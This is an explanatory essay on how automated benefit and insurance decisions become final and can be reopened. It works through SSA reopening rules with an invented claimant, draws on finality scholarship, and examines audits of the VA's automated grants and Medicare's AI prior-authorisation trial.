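# Keeping automated high-stakes decisions correctable after they become final

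## What it means for an automated decision to become final

Public agencies, insurers and lenders now use software to decide claims, or to prepare decisions that their staff then sign. Some of these decisions are wrong, but the person affected has only a limited time to object. After that, the decision stands whether or not it was right, a rule that lawyers call finality. Separate, narrower rules determine whether anyone may reopen a final decision. The example below shows how these rules fit together. It uses an invented claimant and invented software that rejects her claim, but the rules are those of the US Social Security Administration, the federal agency that pays pensions and disability benefits.

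### From refusal to finality

Ruth Palmer, 52, claims disability insurance after a back injury stops her from working in a warehouse. A program reads the documents in her file (an application form, an earnings record and eleven pages of medical reports), checks them against the legal conditions and turns the claim down. The recorded reason is that her injury will heal within a few months. The standard for this first decision is the preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the conclusion more likely to be true must be accepted. The Social Security Administration's § 404.902, *Administrative actions that are initial determinations*, also requires the agency to state the important facts and give its reasons.

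The letter to Palmer is dated 2 March 2026. In it, the agency must explain the result, the reasons and the effect in simple language and, because it is refusing a disability claim, set out the evidence. The agency's § 404.904, *Notice of the initial determination* (2007), also requires it to tell her that she may ask for reconsideration, the usual first stage of appeal. Under § 404.909, *How to request reconsideration*, she has 60 days from the day she receives the letter to do so. Because the agency assumes that the post takes five days, Illinois Legal Aid Online puts the practical limit at 65 days from the date on the letter, which gives Palmer until 6 May.

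Palmer lets the deadline pass, perhaps because she is too ill to write or because she believes the letter. The refusal becomes final on 7 May, because under the regulation (reproduced by the legal database Casemine) a claimant who does not ask for review in time loses the right to it. Finality is the rule that a decision stands after a deadline or a last appeal, even if it is wrong. If Palmer had appealed at every stage and lost the last appeal, the refusal would have become final later. The refusal already has practical force before 7 May, because she receives no money, but on that day she also loses the power to make somebody look at it again.

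She can still ask in writing for more time to appeal, giving a good reason for being late, or ask the agency to reopen the decision. The agency may refuse either request. Under its § 404.903, *Administrative actions that are not initial determinations*, she cannot appeal either refusal within the agency or in court.

### Appeal and reopening

An appeal is a challenge made within the ordinary time limit, before the decision is final. Reopening means examining a decision again after it has become final. The distinction is a legal one, so a late challenge can still count as an appeal. Palmer's would if she spent April in hospital and the agency accepted that as good cause for lateness. In its manual for Supplemental Security Income, a separate benefit for people with little income, the Social Security Administration (2026) states that the limits on reopening do not apply once the agency extends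 the time to appeal.

The agency must reconsider if Palmer appeals, even if her only reason is that she disagrees, but it can refuse a request to reopen. Even in the first year, when any reason will do, the Social Security Administration (2021) instructs its staff that reopening is "not 'automatic'" and that they can deny a request if they see no reason to revise. Another of its manuals, written for its judges and Appeals Council, leaves reopening to the agency's discretion even when there is new and important evidence. Palmer may not get a full second examination. The income-support manual, *SI 04070.005 Title XVI Administrative Finality Definitions* (2005), describes a "threshold review", a preliminary look at the file to decide whether to reopen without further investigation. If the agency decides not to reopen, the claimant cannot appeal that decision.

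The grounds for reopening a decision narrow as time passes. The agency's § 404.988, *Conditions for reopening*, sets the periods, and the eCFR's *§ 404.989 Good cause for reopening* lists what counts as good cause. The following timetable applies both sections to Palmer's letter of 2 March 2026.

| Until | Route | What she needs | Can she appeal a refusal to look again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | Appeal | Disagreement | Yes |
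| 2 March 2027 | Reopening | Any reason | No |
| 2 March 2030 | Reopening | New and material evidence, a clerical error in computing benefits, or an error that the evidence already considered clearly shows on its face | No |
| No end date | Reopening | For a case like hers, a clerical error or an error on the face of the evidence already considered | No |

As the last row shows, after four years Palmer can no longer seek reopening based on a newly found medical scan, but can still do so if the program misread a page already in the file. The regulation has other exceptions without a time limit, for fraud or for a death that somebody proves later, but none of them fits an ordinary dispute about a bad back. Other systems do the opposite and accept only new evidence as a reason for reopening.

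### The five settings of a reopening rule

Any rule for reopening a decision sets five things. The *ground* is an accepted reason for reopening it, such as new evidence or a clerical error. The *burden* determines who must establish that ground, and the *standard of proof* determines how convincingly they must do so. The *deadline* is how long they have, and the *decider* is whoever rules on the request.

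The standard for reopening a decision can matter as much as the ground. Suppose two doctors in Palmer's file disagree, and a fair reader would put the odds at 60 to 40 in her favour. The first decision should have gone her way, because 60 per cent is more likely than not. Yet it would be hard to argue that the evidence "clearly shows on its face that an error was made", as the good-cause rule requires, so the program's wrong refusal may well survive a reopening request. The Railroad Retirement Board, which pays benefits to railway workers, words a similar ground differently. CustomsMobile's *§ 349.2*, a copy of the Board's regulation, allows reopening within four years if the decision "was not reasonably consistent with the evidence of record". That sounds a little more forgiving, though much would depend on how officials apply it.

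Automation can make the burden of proof harder to meet. A claimant can dispute a sentence in a human official's reasons, but the explanation for a software refusal may lie in a rule or data field that only the agency or its supplier can inspect. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that people found automated benefit decisions hard to challenge because the systems lacked audit trails, the records from which someone could reconstruct the reasons for a decision. If no such trail exists, or if Palmer has no right to see it, a rule that requires her to prove a software fault is of little use to her.

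The one-year and four-year periods in Palmer's case run from the date of the notice, even if she doesn't learn of the mistake, and couldn't have, until later. The Social Security Administration's *Time Limit for Reopening Final Determinations and Decisions* lists several bodies that can decide whether to reopen a case: a local field office, the state office that judges disability, a reviewing office, an administrative law judge or the Appeals Council. The agency can also start a reopening without a request. If the original decision was automated, it also matters whether a person makes the second one, because the same program run on the same eleven pages will most likely produce the same answer.

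One restrictive setting can make a correction rule ineffective even when the others are generous. A rule might allow challenges based on any kind of error, at any time, on modest proof, before an independent judge, and still correct almost nothing because the claimant has to supply logs she cannot obtain.

### Software that decides, recommends or summarises

Palmer's refusal was a *fully automated decision*, meaning that no person took part in it. The UK's data protection regulator, then the Information Commissioner's Office, used a slightly wider test in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). It counted a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, which includes decisions where a person clicks "approve" without thinking. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death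 Claims* (2026) describes one such system, which can grant a claim for veterans' death benefits without human involvement at any stage.

More often, perhaps, the software produces a recommendation and a person signs it. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, is testing this arrangement in six states under the name WISeR. Technology companies use AI to review doctors' requests for certain procedures before treatment, and a licensed clinician must sign off before a request is formally denied, according to PYMNTS (*Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*). The digital rights group EFF, a critic of the programme, sued for records of it. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reports delays and denials of care, but delays alone do not show how closely the clinicians read what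 they sign.

A signature alone does not show that a person was meaningfully involved in a decision. The law firm Stevens & Bolton, explaining the British guidance, writes that the human decision-maker must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to override it. Organisations seem to fall short of this at least some of the time. In the impact assessment for its guidance, the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

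In a third arrangement, a person makes the whole judgment but reads material that software has prepared. An examiner might decide Palmer's claim from a one-page *machine summary* of her medical reports. If the summary leaves out the surgeon's opinion, the examiner can reason well from that page and still refuse a good claim. The examiner's written reasons will also look sound, so only someone who goes back to the original reports will find the omission.

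British legal safeguards, which include a right to human intervention and a right to contest the decision, apply only to significant decisions made without real human involvement. The appeal deadline, however, does not depend on whether a human was involved. Palmer has 60 days from the letter to appeal, whether a program refused her, a clerk signed the program's refusal, or an examiner relied on a faulty summary.

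Finality causes problems in each case, for somewhat different reasons. When a fully automated refusal becomes final, possibly no one has read the file. When an official has signed an automated recommendation, the name on the record may persuade a later official that somebody has already checked the case. An official who decided from a summary may sincerely remember having considered the evidence. Anyone handling a request to reopen a case therefore needs to know which documents a person actually read, and the word "reviewed" on a form does not show this.

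### Wrong decisions and three kinds of error

A *wrong denial* is a refusal of something to which the person was entitled on the true facts and the correct law. A *wrong grant* is an approval of something to which the person was not entitled, as when the program pays Palmer although her back would have allowed her to work. Finality protects both kinds of error because it binds the agency as well as the claimant. A person who has received benefits for years therefore does not have to prove her case again whenever an official has doubts. The Social Security rules allow a decision to be reopened at any time for an error on the face of the evidence, but only if the decision went at least partly against a party. This helps people who were wrongly denied without giving the agency an equal power to take back wrong grants.

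*Correctability* is the share of wrong decisions that are in the end put right, whether through appeal or through reopening. If a program wrongly refuses 100 people and 30 of them eventually get their benefit, correctability for those refusals is 30 per cent. The measure is distinct from accuracy, and the two combine in a simple way:

share of all decisions left wrong = error rate × (1 − correctability)

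A program that gets 5 per cent of cases wrong, but has nine in ten of its errors corrected, leaves 0.5 per cent of its decisions permanently wrong. That is half as many as a program that gets only 1 per cent wrong but never has an error corrected. This comparison ignores what people go through while they wait for a correction. It also requires a full count of wrong decisions, which nobody has because some are never discovered.

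Whether a particular error can be put right depends largely on where the proof of it lies. Palmer's refusal could be wrong in any of these ways:

- A *visible error* is one that a careful reader could find in the original file. On page nine her surgeon calls the injury permanent, and the program recorded it as temporary.
- A *new-fact error* is one that only evidence from outside the original file can show. A scan that reveals the damage was lying in another hospital and never reached the agency.
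- A *hidden error* is one that neither the file nor any evidence now available can show. She could not sit for an hour that winter, but nobody examined her then, and her back has since changed.

"Original file" here means everything the agency held when it decided, not a summary made from it. If a summary counted, the surgeon's opinion would become a new fact merely because software had left it out. The categories also depend on record-keeping. If the other hospital had sent its scan in time, the same wrong refusal would have contained a visible error. If that hospital now destroys the scan and no other trace of the damage survives, the error becomes hidden. A visible error is one that somebody could see, but a mistake on page nine can still go unnoticed for decades if nobody opens the file.

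Different errors need different kinds of review. In a *closed-record review*, an official re-examines the same file and allows no new evidence, so Palmer can win by pointing to the surgeon's opinion on page nine, which the program misread, but she cannot submit the scan. Under a *new-facts rule*, the agency reviews a decision only if the person brings evidence it has not considered before. Palmer would then get a hearing if she submitted the scan, but not if she relied on the surgeon's opinion, because it was already in the file. She would be worse off for having sent in the decisive document on time. She could perhaps limit the harm by asking the surgeon for a new letter and submitting it as new evidence. Some claimants will manage this, but others will find that the doctor has retired or will never learn that the program misread the page.

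Anyone who designs or evaluates such a system faces two questions. What grounds should be enough to reopen a final decision that software made or shaped? And how many wrong decisions go uncorrected if only new facts can reopen them?

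## Why legal systems close cases

The fullest defence of finality comes from American criminal law. By the early 1960s federal courts were re-examining more and more state convictions through habeas corpus, a procedure in which a prisoner asks a court to decide whether his imprisonment is lawful. Two critics of this practice, the Harvard law professor Paul Bator and the federal judge Henry Friendly, set out most of the arguments for finality that lawyers still use. Some of these arguments apply to automated decisions better than others.

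### Fallible reviewers

Bator's *Finality in Criminal Law and Federal Habeas Corpus for State Prisoners* (1963) starts from the premise that no procedure can guarantee the truth. A second court that disagrees with the first may be wrong, and so may a third. If the possibility of a mistake alone justified another hearing, there could be no final hearing. Bator therefore wanted the later court to ask only whether the first had given the prisoner a full and fair chance to contest the charge, and to let the conviction stand if it had. On a strict version of this view, even a prisoner who could now prove his innocence would have to ask the governor for clemency, a route the Supreme Court also pointed to in *Herrera v. Collins* (1993).

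This worry hardly arises for some software errors. Anyone who opens Palmer's file can see whether the surgeon on page nine called her injury permanent. The worry is more serious when the decision requires judgement, such as whether her back would have let her do a desk job, because a newer program might answer differently without being any more trustworthy.

Bator also limited his deference to decisions that a fair process had produced. A program's refusal of Palmer before any person has read her eleven pages does not obviously qualify. The agency would probably have to argue that her right to appeal made the whole process fair, even if the first step was crude.

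Friendly's *Is Innocence Irrelevant?* (1970) proposed a different limit. With some exceptions, such as a trial without a lawyer, a prisoner who wanted further review would need both a constitutional complaint and a plausible showing of innocence, by which Friendly meant a fair probability that, on all the evidence, the jury would have had a reasonable doubt. Palmer would similarly need a plausible case that she was disabled, and a missing paragraph in the refusal letter would not be enough.

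That seems a sensible way to direct effort towards wrong results, and it is less strict than a new-facts rule. Friendly's judge would look at old evidence as well as new, so Palmer could rely on page nine. But the test works badly for decisions that rest on a prediction. If a bank's software refuses a woman a loan, she cannot show that she would have repaid it.

### Old evidence and settled plans

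Witnesses forget and die, so a retrial after ten years may be less accurate than a flawed first trial. Recorded inputs last better. Palmer's eleven pages will read the same in 2036, and an agency that has kept the program can run it on them again. But facts that nobody recorded, such as how long she could sit in the winter of 2026, still become harder to establish over time. A decision's age is therefore a weak reason for refusing to look for a visible error and a better one for refusing to investigate a new-fact error. The Social Security time limits roughly follow this distinction.

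Finality also protects people who have planned around a decision, though this matters more for some decisions than for others. Hardly anyone would plan around the refusal of Palmer's claim. But if the agency wrongly pays her for six years, she will spend the money, and a demand for repayment could ruin her. Decisions that ration something scarce are even harder to correct, because by the time a council discovers that its software ranked two families in the wrong order, the wrong one is living in the flat. Automation changes little of this for a single case, but reopening a whole group of decisions could upset a budget.

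### Care over the first decision

Bator feared that judges would take less care if they expected someone else to make the final decision. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) comes close to the opposite conclusion. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, models an official who wants to depart from the correct decision without triggering an appeal. If the correct decision is *d* and an appeal costs a party *c*, a party will appeal only when the decision is worse for them than *d* by more than *c*. The official therefore stays between *d* − *c* and *d* + *c*. If the correct award is $1,000 and an appeal costs $200, an official who wants to underpay can award $800 without triggering an appeal. Cheaper appeals narrow this range and so improve first decisions.

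In Shavell's basic model, nobody appeals because officials anticipate the threat. That makes appeals cheaper than random checks, which deter only if somebody carries them out. When officials cannot predict who will appeal, some people do appeal, and Shavell accepts that the system may then cost more than it is worth. Hübert (2019) gives some support to Bator's fear with a model in which appeals by losing parties allow even unbiased judges to put less effort into getting cases right. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether the prospect of appeal makes judges more careful.

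A program does not become more accurate because a court may overrule it, so any extra care has to come from the people who build, buy and test it. They have a reason to take that care only if they lose something when a court reverses the program's decisions.

Shavell's model also has a gap where only one side can appeal, and his example is Social Security. A claimant will contest an award that is too low but never one that is too high. Morse (2020), in *When Robots Make Legal Mistakes*, applies similar reasoning to automated decisions. Susan Morse, a law professor at the University of Texas, uses "robot" for any automated system that makes legal decisions by itself, including tax software. She sorts mistakes into a two-by-two table, by whether a private or a government system made them and whether it was too lax or too strict:

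- If private tax software is too lax and claims a deduction that the law does not allow, the government can challenge it.
- If the same software is too strict and leaves out a lawful deduction, the customer overpays and the government has no reason to object.
- If a government system is too strict and refuses a benefit because of a document that the law does not require, the claimant can challenge the refusal.
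- If a government system is too lax and pays without the required evidence, the recipient will not complain, and usually nobody else has the legal right to sue.

Only two of these mistakes, the lax private one and the strict government one, are likely to be challenged. Morse argues that private software will therefore become too cautious and government software too generous, especially if nobody can explain how the software reached its answers, because unexplained decisions are hard to defend. In one of her examples, a Houston school district scored teachers with a secret algorithm and faced a legal challenge from their union. The district could disclose how the scores worked, or it could stop ranking teachers against one another, which would be easier to defend and might also give them more job security. Morse considers the wish to avoid challenges one incentive among several, and thinks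 the profit motive may outweigh it.

Her prediction that government software will be generous depends on claimants contesting refusals, and finality limits how long they can do so. After 6 May Palmer can no longer insist on a review, so the mistaken refusal of her claim will go uncontested. An agency whose auditors look for overpayments, and whose claimants seldom appeal, would have reason to tune its software towards refusal. This could happen without bad intent. If developers measure accuracy by how few decisions are overturned on appeal, they count every uncontested mistake as a success, and each round of tuning may produce more of them.

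### Cost and the people who come forward

Friendly thought the worst effect of repeated review was the drain on judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) explains how a legal system can correct mistakes without paying to review every case. Losing parties often know something about whether the decision was wrong. If they choose whether to appeal, the higher tribunal hears only some cases, and those should include a higher proportion of mistakes than cases in general.

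Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. A random check of 105 refusals would find ten or eleven mistakes. If 60 of the wrongly refused people appeal, and only 45 of the other 900, then checking the 105 appeals would find 60 mistakes. Appeals find more mistakes than a random check because appealing takes effort, and people are less willing to make that effort for a hopeless case. Now suppose a chatbot can write the appeal, and 80 of the wrongly refused and 360 of the others send one in. The agency can correct 20 more mistakes, but it has 440 appeals to read, and fewer than one in five is justified. Justice Robert Jackson warned in 1953 that a flood of worthless petitions would bury the occasional good one.

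Another weakness of the theory is that it assumes people can tell when they have been wronged, and Palmer may simply believe the letter. In a reply to the 1995 article, Schwartz objected that Shavell lets losing parties choose whether to appeal but treats the number of cases reaching the first court as fixed. Shavell (2010) notes a further problem, which is that an appellant may gain less from a reversal than society does. Software widens that gap because an appeal that exposes a faulty rule could help thousands of other claimants, but Palmer would weigh only her own benefit against the trouble of appealing.

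Recent caseloads suggest that easier drafting is already changing who files. Australia's Fair Work Commission, a national tribunal for workplace disputes, received slightly more than 30,000 applications a year until around 2023, according to Dynamic Business. The Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports 44,039 in the ten months to April 2026, a pace of about 53,000 a year. The Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, said "the only reasonable inference" was that AI is the main cause, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. The general manager is more cautious and lists other pressures on the tribunal, including several major cases and the effects of a court ruling. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) describes preliminary research by the Commission, which found that 40 to 50 per cent of applicants in dismissal and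 related disputes used AI to prepare their claims.

In the United States, the change shows up among people who sue without a lawyer. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that their share of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 per cent from 2005 to 2022. In the 2025 financial year, people without a lawyer brought 62 per cent more of these cases than in 2019, while cases in which everyone had a lawyer fell by 3 per cent. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined 2.8 million filings and found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer was almost flat before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose by about three percentage points a year. The timing is consistent with AI being a cause but does not prove it.

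The rise in filings has not brought more success. In a sample of civil rights and other statutory cases, Cohen-Sasson used features of the writing to identify complaints that AI had probably helped to draft. These cited more law than the rest, but courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. Identifying AI drafting is uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) found signs of it in more than a third of the complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, but one detector flagged between 10 and 98 per cent of the same complaints depending on its settings.

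Courts and tribunals have begun to push back against AI filings. Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's appeal court warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to them (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). Since 20 October 2026, the Fair Work Commission has required parties to disclose their use of AI and verify its output (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026, *Mopping up AI Slop*).

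Nearly all of these figures are for new claims, not requests to reopen old decisions, so they are only indirect evidence of how many requests a generous reopening rule would attract. The surge is also uneven. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer fell by 2.3 percentage points in federal Social Security cases, the kind Palmer might eventually bring.

For an agency facing such a surge, the work each request takes depends on what the agency has to check. Re-running a recorded file on a corrected program may take very little work, and an official can look up page nine in minutes, but a new allegation needs investigation. Dynamic Business reports that Hatcher described a dismissed worker who used AI to prepare a claim with a partly invented story in under ten minutes. A new-facts rule may therefore be a poor defence against easily prepared applications, because it rewards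 people for producing new material.

### New Orleans waives finality

New Orleans is a rare example of prosecutors choosing not to insist that convictions stay final. Jason Williams became district attorney, the city's chief prosecutor, in January 2021 and set up a civil rights division to review old cases. *Finality is Not the Last Word* (Sarma, 2026) describes how the division waived finality and related procedural defences in many of them through 2024. A judge could then consider whether a conviction was sound, or the two sides could agree a new plea and sentence.

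The division began with people convicted by non-unanimous juries. Louisiana ended such verdicts in 2018 and the Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 2020, but neither change helped prisoners whose cases were already final. According to Axios' *New Orleans DA faces conservative backlash for voiding old sentences* (2024), 326 people were still in prison on such verdicts when Williams took office. By September 2024, his office said it had intervened in at least 350 cases of all kinds, about two a week.

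Two a week does not look like a flood, and defending finality also had drawbacks. Before 2021, innocence groups generally had to go to court to obtain records and then litigate for years to present their evidence, according to a description of a grant to the project by the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a federal funding agency. Patrick Brown spent 29 years in prison for a rape he did not commit. His stepdaughter, the victim, had been asking prosecutors to review the case since 2002, but nobody investigated until Williams took office, according to *Wrongful rape conviction vacated after 29 years*, from the Orleans Parish District Attorney's Office. Sarma concludes that the New Orleans experience contradicts several assumptions behind finality.

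The numbers don't fully support that conclusion about the cost argument, because they count cases, not staff hours or court time, and Williams's office chose which cases to take up. A right that any prisoner could invoke might have led to many more. Setting a conviction aside also doesn't always end the work. The Associated Press (2021) reported that prosecutors were prosecuting 17 of the first 22 cases again after the office asked a court to overturn the split-jury convictions. Some of the 22 convictions dated from the 1970s, so old evidence was a problem, whereas a benefits agency that rereads a file doesn't have to find witnesses.

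The main political objection, which is close to Friendly's complaint, came from Louisiana's attorney general, Liz Murrill, who told a state senate hearing in 2024 that almost none of the people granted relief had claimed to be innocent. She also contrasted about 40 grants of relief in New Orleans that year with one in each of two neighbouring districts, according to ABC News' *Louisiana legislators grill New Orleans DA*. Williams attributed the difference to the city's history of police and prosecutorial misconduct. Since August 2024, state law has required his office to notify the attorney general of such cases and allowed her to intervene, so a case may now need a contested hearing even when the prosecutor and the prisoner agree.

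## Who notices an error and asks for review

In New Orleans, prosecutors chose which old convictions to re-examine, but most agencies and insurers wait for somebody to complain, so many errors never reach a reviewer. The person affected has to receive the decision, learn the reasons for it, realise that it is wrong, file a challenge and meet the deadline. If four in five wrongly refused people get past each step, only about 33 in 100 get past all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). However fair the reviewer is, correctability then cannot exceed about 33 per cent unless somebody else finds the remaining errors.

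### Missing letters and wrong reasons

WISeR, Medicare's trial of AI review in six states, had trouble notifying doctors and patients of decisions. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes warnings to the contractors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. In February 2026, CMS learned that Zyter, the contractor for Arizona, had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to issue a first decision within three days. CMS also asked Virtix Health, in Washington state, about blank or incomplete letters.

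Genzeon and Zyter largely blamed a rushed start, and Zyter added that its faults were technical and did not affect the clinical review. Although Hanson notes that the warnings do not establish that any patient lost necessary care, a patient who receives a blank letter has little to contest.

A full letter can also give the wrong reasons. Paul Rushing, an Army veteran who had a stroke at 54, claimed disability benefits from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). According to NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, the refusal discussed medical problems unrelated to his and relied on a finding attributed to his doctor, on a question the doctor had never evaluated. Rushing concluded that somebody had pasted in text from another veteran's letter. That mistake was easy to notice, but the reason in Palmer's letter sounds plausible, and she would need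 to know what her surgeon wrote to see the problem.

### The VA's automated death benefits

In its April 2026 review, the VA Office of Inspector General found faulty explanations in almost every decision it studied. The review covered about 8,100 death benefits that software granted to veterans' survivors between September 2023 and August 2024. Auditors drew a random sample of 160, half of them cases in which high blood pressure contributed to the death, and weighted the results to represent the whole group. They estimated that at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect.

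None of the 160 sampled decisions listed the evidence properly, and most named only the death certificate. In 145 cases the letter left out the favourable findings, facts that VA has already accepted in the survivor's favour. These findings bind later VA decision-makers unless they are clearly wrong, so a survivor who never hears of them may not know to rely on them.

The evidence supported most of the grants, so 98 per cent is not the share of outcomes that were wrong. Only nine of the 160 decisions had an error that affected money. The auditors estimated from those nine that the whole group had 418 such errors, or about 5 per cent. Because nine is a small number, they instead reported a cautious minimum of about 190 decisions, or 2 per cent, and $2.7 million in improper payments. The software granted some benefits for deaths unrelated to military service, but it also failed to pay some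 spouses an allowance for a caregiver.

Survivors are unlikely to report either kind of mistake. As Morse points out, people do not contest overpayments. A survivor who receives too little may not suspect it, because her claim was granted. The software sends VA staff any claim it cannot grant, so the review did not measure wrong refusals.

A VA analyst had reported the defect in the evidence lists in April 2020, but the department closed the report that month without acting on it. VA's routine checks were also weaker for automated decisions. The checklist for human decisions covers the summary of evidence, the handling of the claim and the overall result. The checklist for automated decisions mainly covers whether the software extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right result, so a checker could pass a decision with a defective letter.

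VA replied that checklists for human work are designed to catch variation between people, which software with fixed rules does not have. That is a fair reason to use different checklists, but a mistake in a fixed rule recurs in every letter. VA agreed to revise the checklist but maintained that its automated decisions comply with all legal requirements.

### Accuracy by issue and by claim

VA's accuracy rate for disability claims depends on whether it counts issues or whole claims. One claim often contains several issues, such as a knee injury and hearing loss, and the claim counts as accurate only if it contains no error. In 2026, accuracy was 94 per cent by issue but 83.31 per cent by claim.

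Both figures can describe the same work. If each issue has a 94 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent, a claim with three issues has an 83 per cent chance of having no errors (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.83). The figure by issue doesn't show how many veterans have an error somewhere in their claim, while the figure by claim counts a claim with one minor error the same as a claim with five serious ones. Neither figure separates wrong refusals from wrong grants or shows how many errors cost a veteran money.

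The dispute is also about what VA counts as an error. NOTUS reports that accuracy by claim has risen from about 79 per cent in 2024, and that VA calculates this rate from a random sample. But Lisa Van Haeren, who directs evaluations and audits at the inspector general's office, told NOTUS that VA uses a limited checklist. Her auditors look for any departure from law or policy, and she said, "We find a higher error rate". *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports complaints from VA employees that an automated tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

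Veterans are asking for more reviews. The number of pending higher-level reviews, in which a veteran seeks a second look before going to the appeals board, has doubled since January 2025. This does not by itself prove that accuracy fell, because VA has been deciding more claims and refusing a larger share of them (39 per cent in late 2025, up from 35 per cent in the 2024 financial year), so more people have a decision to challenge.

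### What appeals reveal about refusals

The private insurers that provide Medicare cover through Medicare Advantage often require prior authorisation, meaning that they must approve a treatment before they agree to pay for it. In 2024 they refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part, or 7.7 per cent of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Only 11.5 per cent of those refusals led to an appeal, but the insurers reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed refusals at least partly. The data do not separate patients who missed the appeal deadline from those who accepted the refusal.

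The reversals do not establish that four in five of all refusals were wrong. Shavell argued that people with stronger cases are more likely to appeal. Some reversals also do not correct an error in the first decision. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document the insurer needed.

Insurers may also reverse refusals for strategic reasons. If an insurer upholds a refusal, the case can go to an independent reviewer, and being overruled there hurts the plan's public quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers who expect few appeals may prefer to grant the ones they receive.

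The gap in the evidence is easy to see in a formula. If *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal, *w* the share of appealed refusals that were wrong, and *u* the share of the others that were wrong, then:

share of all refusals that were wrong = (*a* × *w*) + ((1 − *a*) × *u*)

If every reversal corrected an error and every other appealed refusal was right, then *a* is 0.115, *w* is 0.807, and the first part comes to 9 per cent. Nobody knows *u*, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if *u* is zero, to 98 per cent, if *u* is one.

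Reversal rates are just as unreliable for comparing services. In the table below, the last column is the product of the two before it. The three middle rows come from KFF's account of work by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), including *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026).

| Refusals of prior authorisation | Share appealed | Share of appealed refusals reversed | Share of all refusals reversed on appeal |
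|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Traditional Medicare, selected services, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% |

Among appealed refusals, the reversal rate for nursing facilities is more than two and a half times the rate for long-term care hospitals, but the shares of all refusals reversed are much closer, at 17 and 13 per cent. Perhaps when more people appeal, more of them have weaker cases, although the services differ in other ways. A 95 per cent reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate. The inspector general plans to examine a sample of post-acute care case files next, according to a passage quoted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026).

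*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), an earlier report by the same office, HHS OIG, examined a random sample of refusals that 15 large insurers issued during one week in June 2019. The office's reviewers objected to 33 of 247, or 13 per cent, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). A summary by the physical therapists' association APTA (2022) lists causes including clinical criteria that Medicare does not use, demands for unnecessary documents, and mistakes by staff and computers. Since the reviewers worked from case files, these were mostly visible errors.

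AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the report misleading because insurers had approved 95 per cent of requests in 2018. If 13 per cent of the refusals were wrong, insurers wrongly refused about 0.65 per cent of all requests. The point is fair for the average request, but it does not help the people whom insurers refused.

In 2019 people appealed 7.5 per cent of refusals, and insurers reversed just over eight in ten of the appealed refusals, or about 6 in every 100 of all refusals. If 13 in every 100 refusals were wrong, as in the sample, appeals corrected at most about half of the errors. The true share would be lower if some reversals followed new documents and did not correct an error. This estimate is rough because it combines a sample from one week at 15 insurers with a year of data from the whole programme.

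### Refusals that never become appeals in WISeR

Appeals may reveal even less about WISeR. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary, but no one can appeal until the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has denied the claim. Someone therefore has to risk the cost of the treatment first. No appeal follows if a resubmitted request succeeds or the patient gives up.

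In KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, an insurance supervisor at an Oklahoma radiology practice said reviewers ask for scans that are already in the file, a visible error that resubmitting might fix. A New Jersey doctor said one patient had gone to hospital for more expensive care by the time approval came.

Appeals matter more because of how the contractors are paid. They receive a percentage of what Medicare saves, and they lose the payment for a refusal if an appeal succeeds. Poor quality scores, which partly reflect accuracy, reduce their payment rates by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to records that EFF obtained. A wrong refusal that nobody appeals may therefore cost a contractor little. CMS argues that other rules discourage wrong refusals, because contractors bear the cost of handling resubmissions and CMS audits their decisions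 and can remove a company that makes too many mistakes.

Sources disagree even on the number of refusals. Using the same release of records, EFF counts more than 20,000 by two contractors in the first three months, while Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, reports 5,944 by two contractors over the same length of time. Both figures count refusals, whether or not they were made in error.

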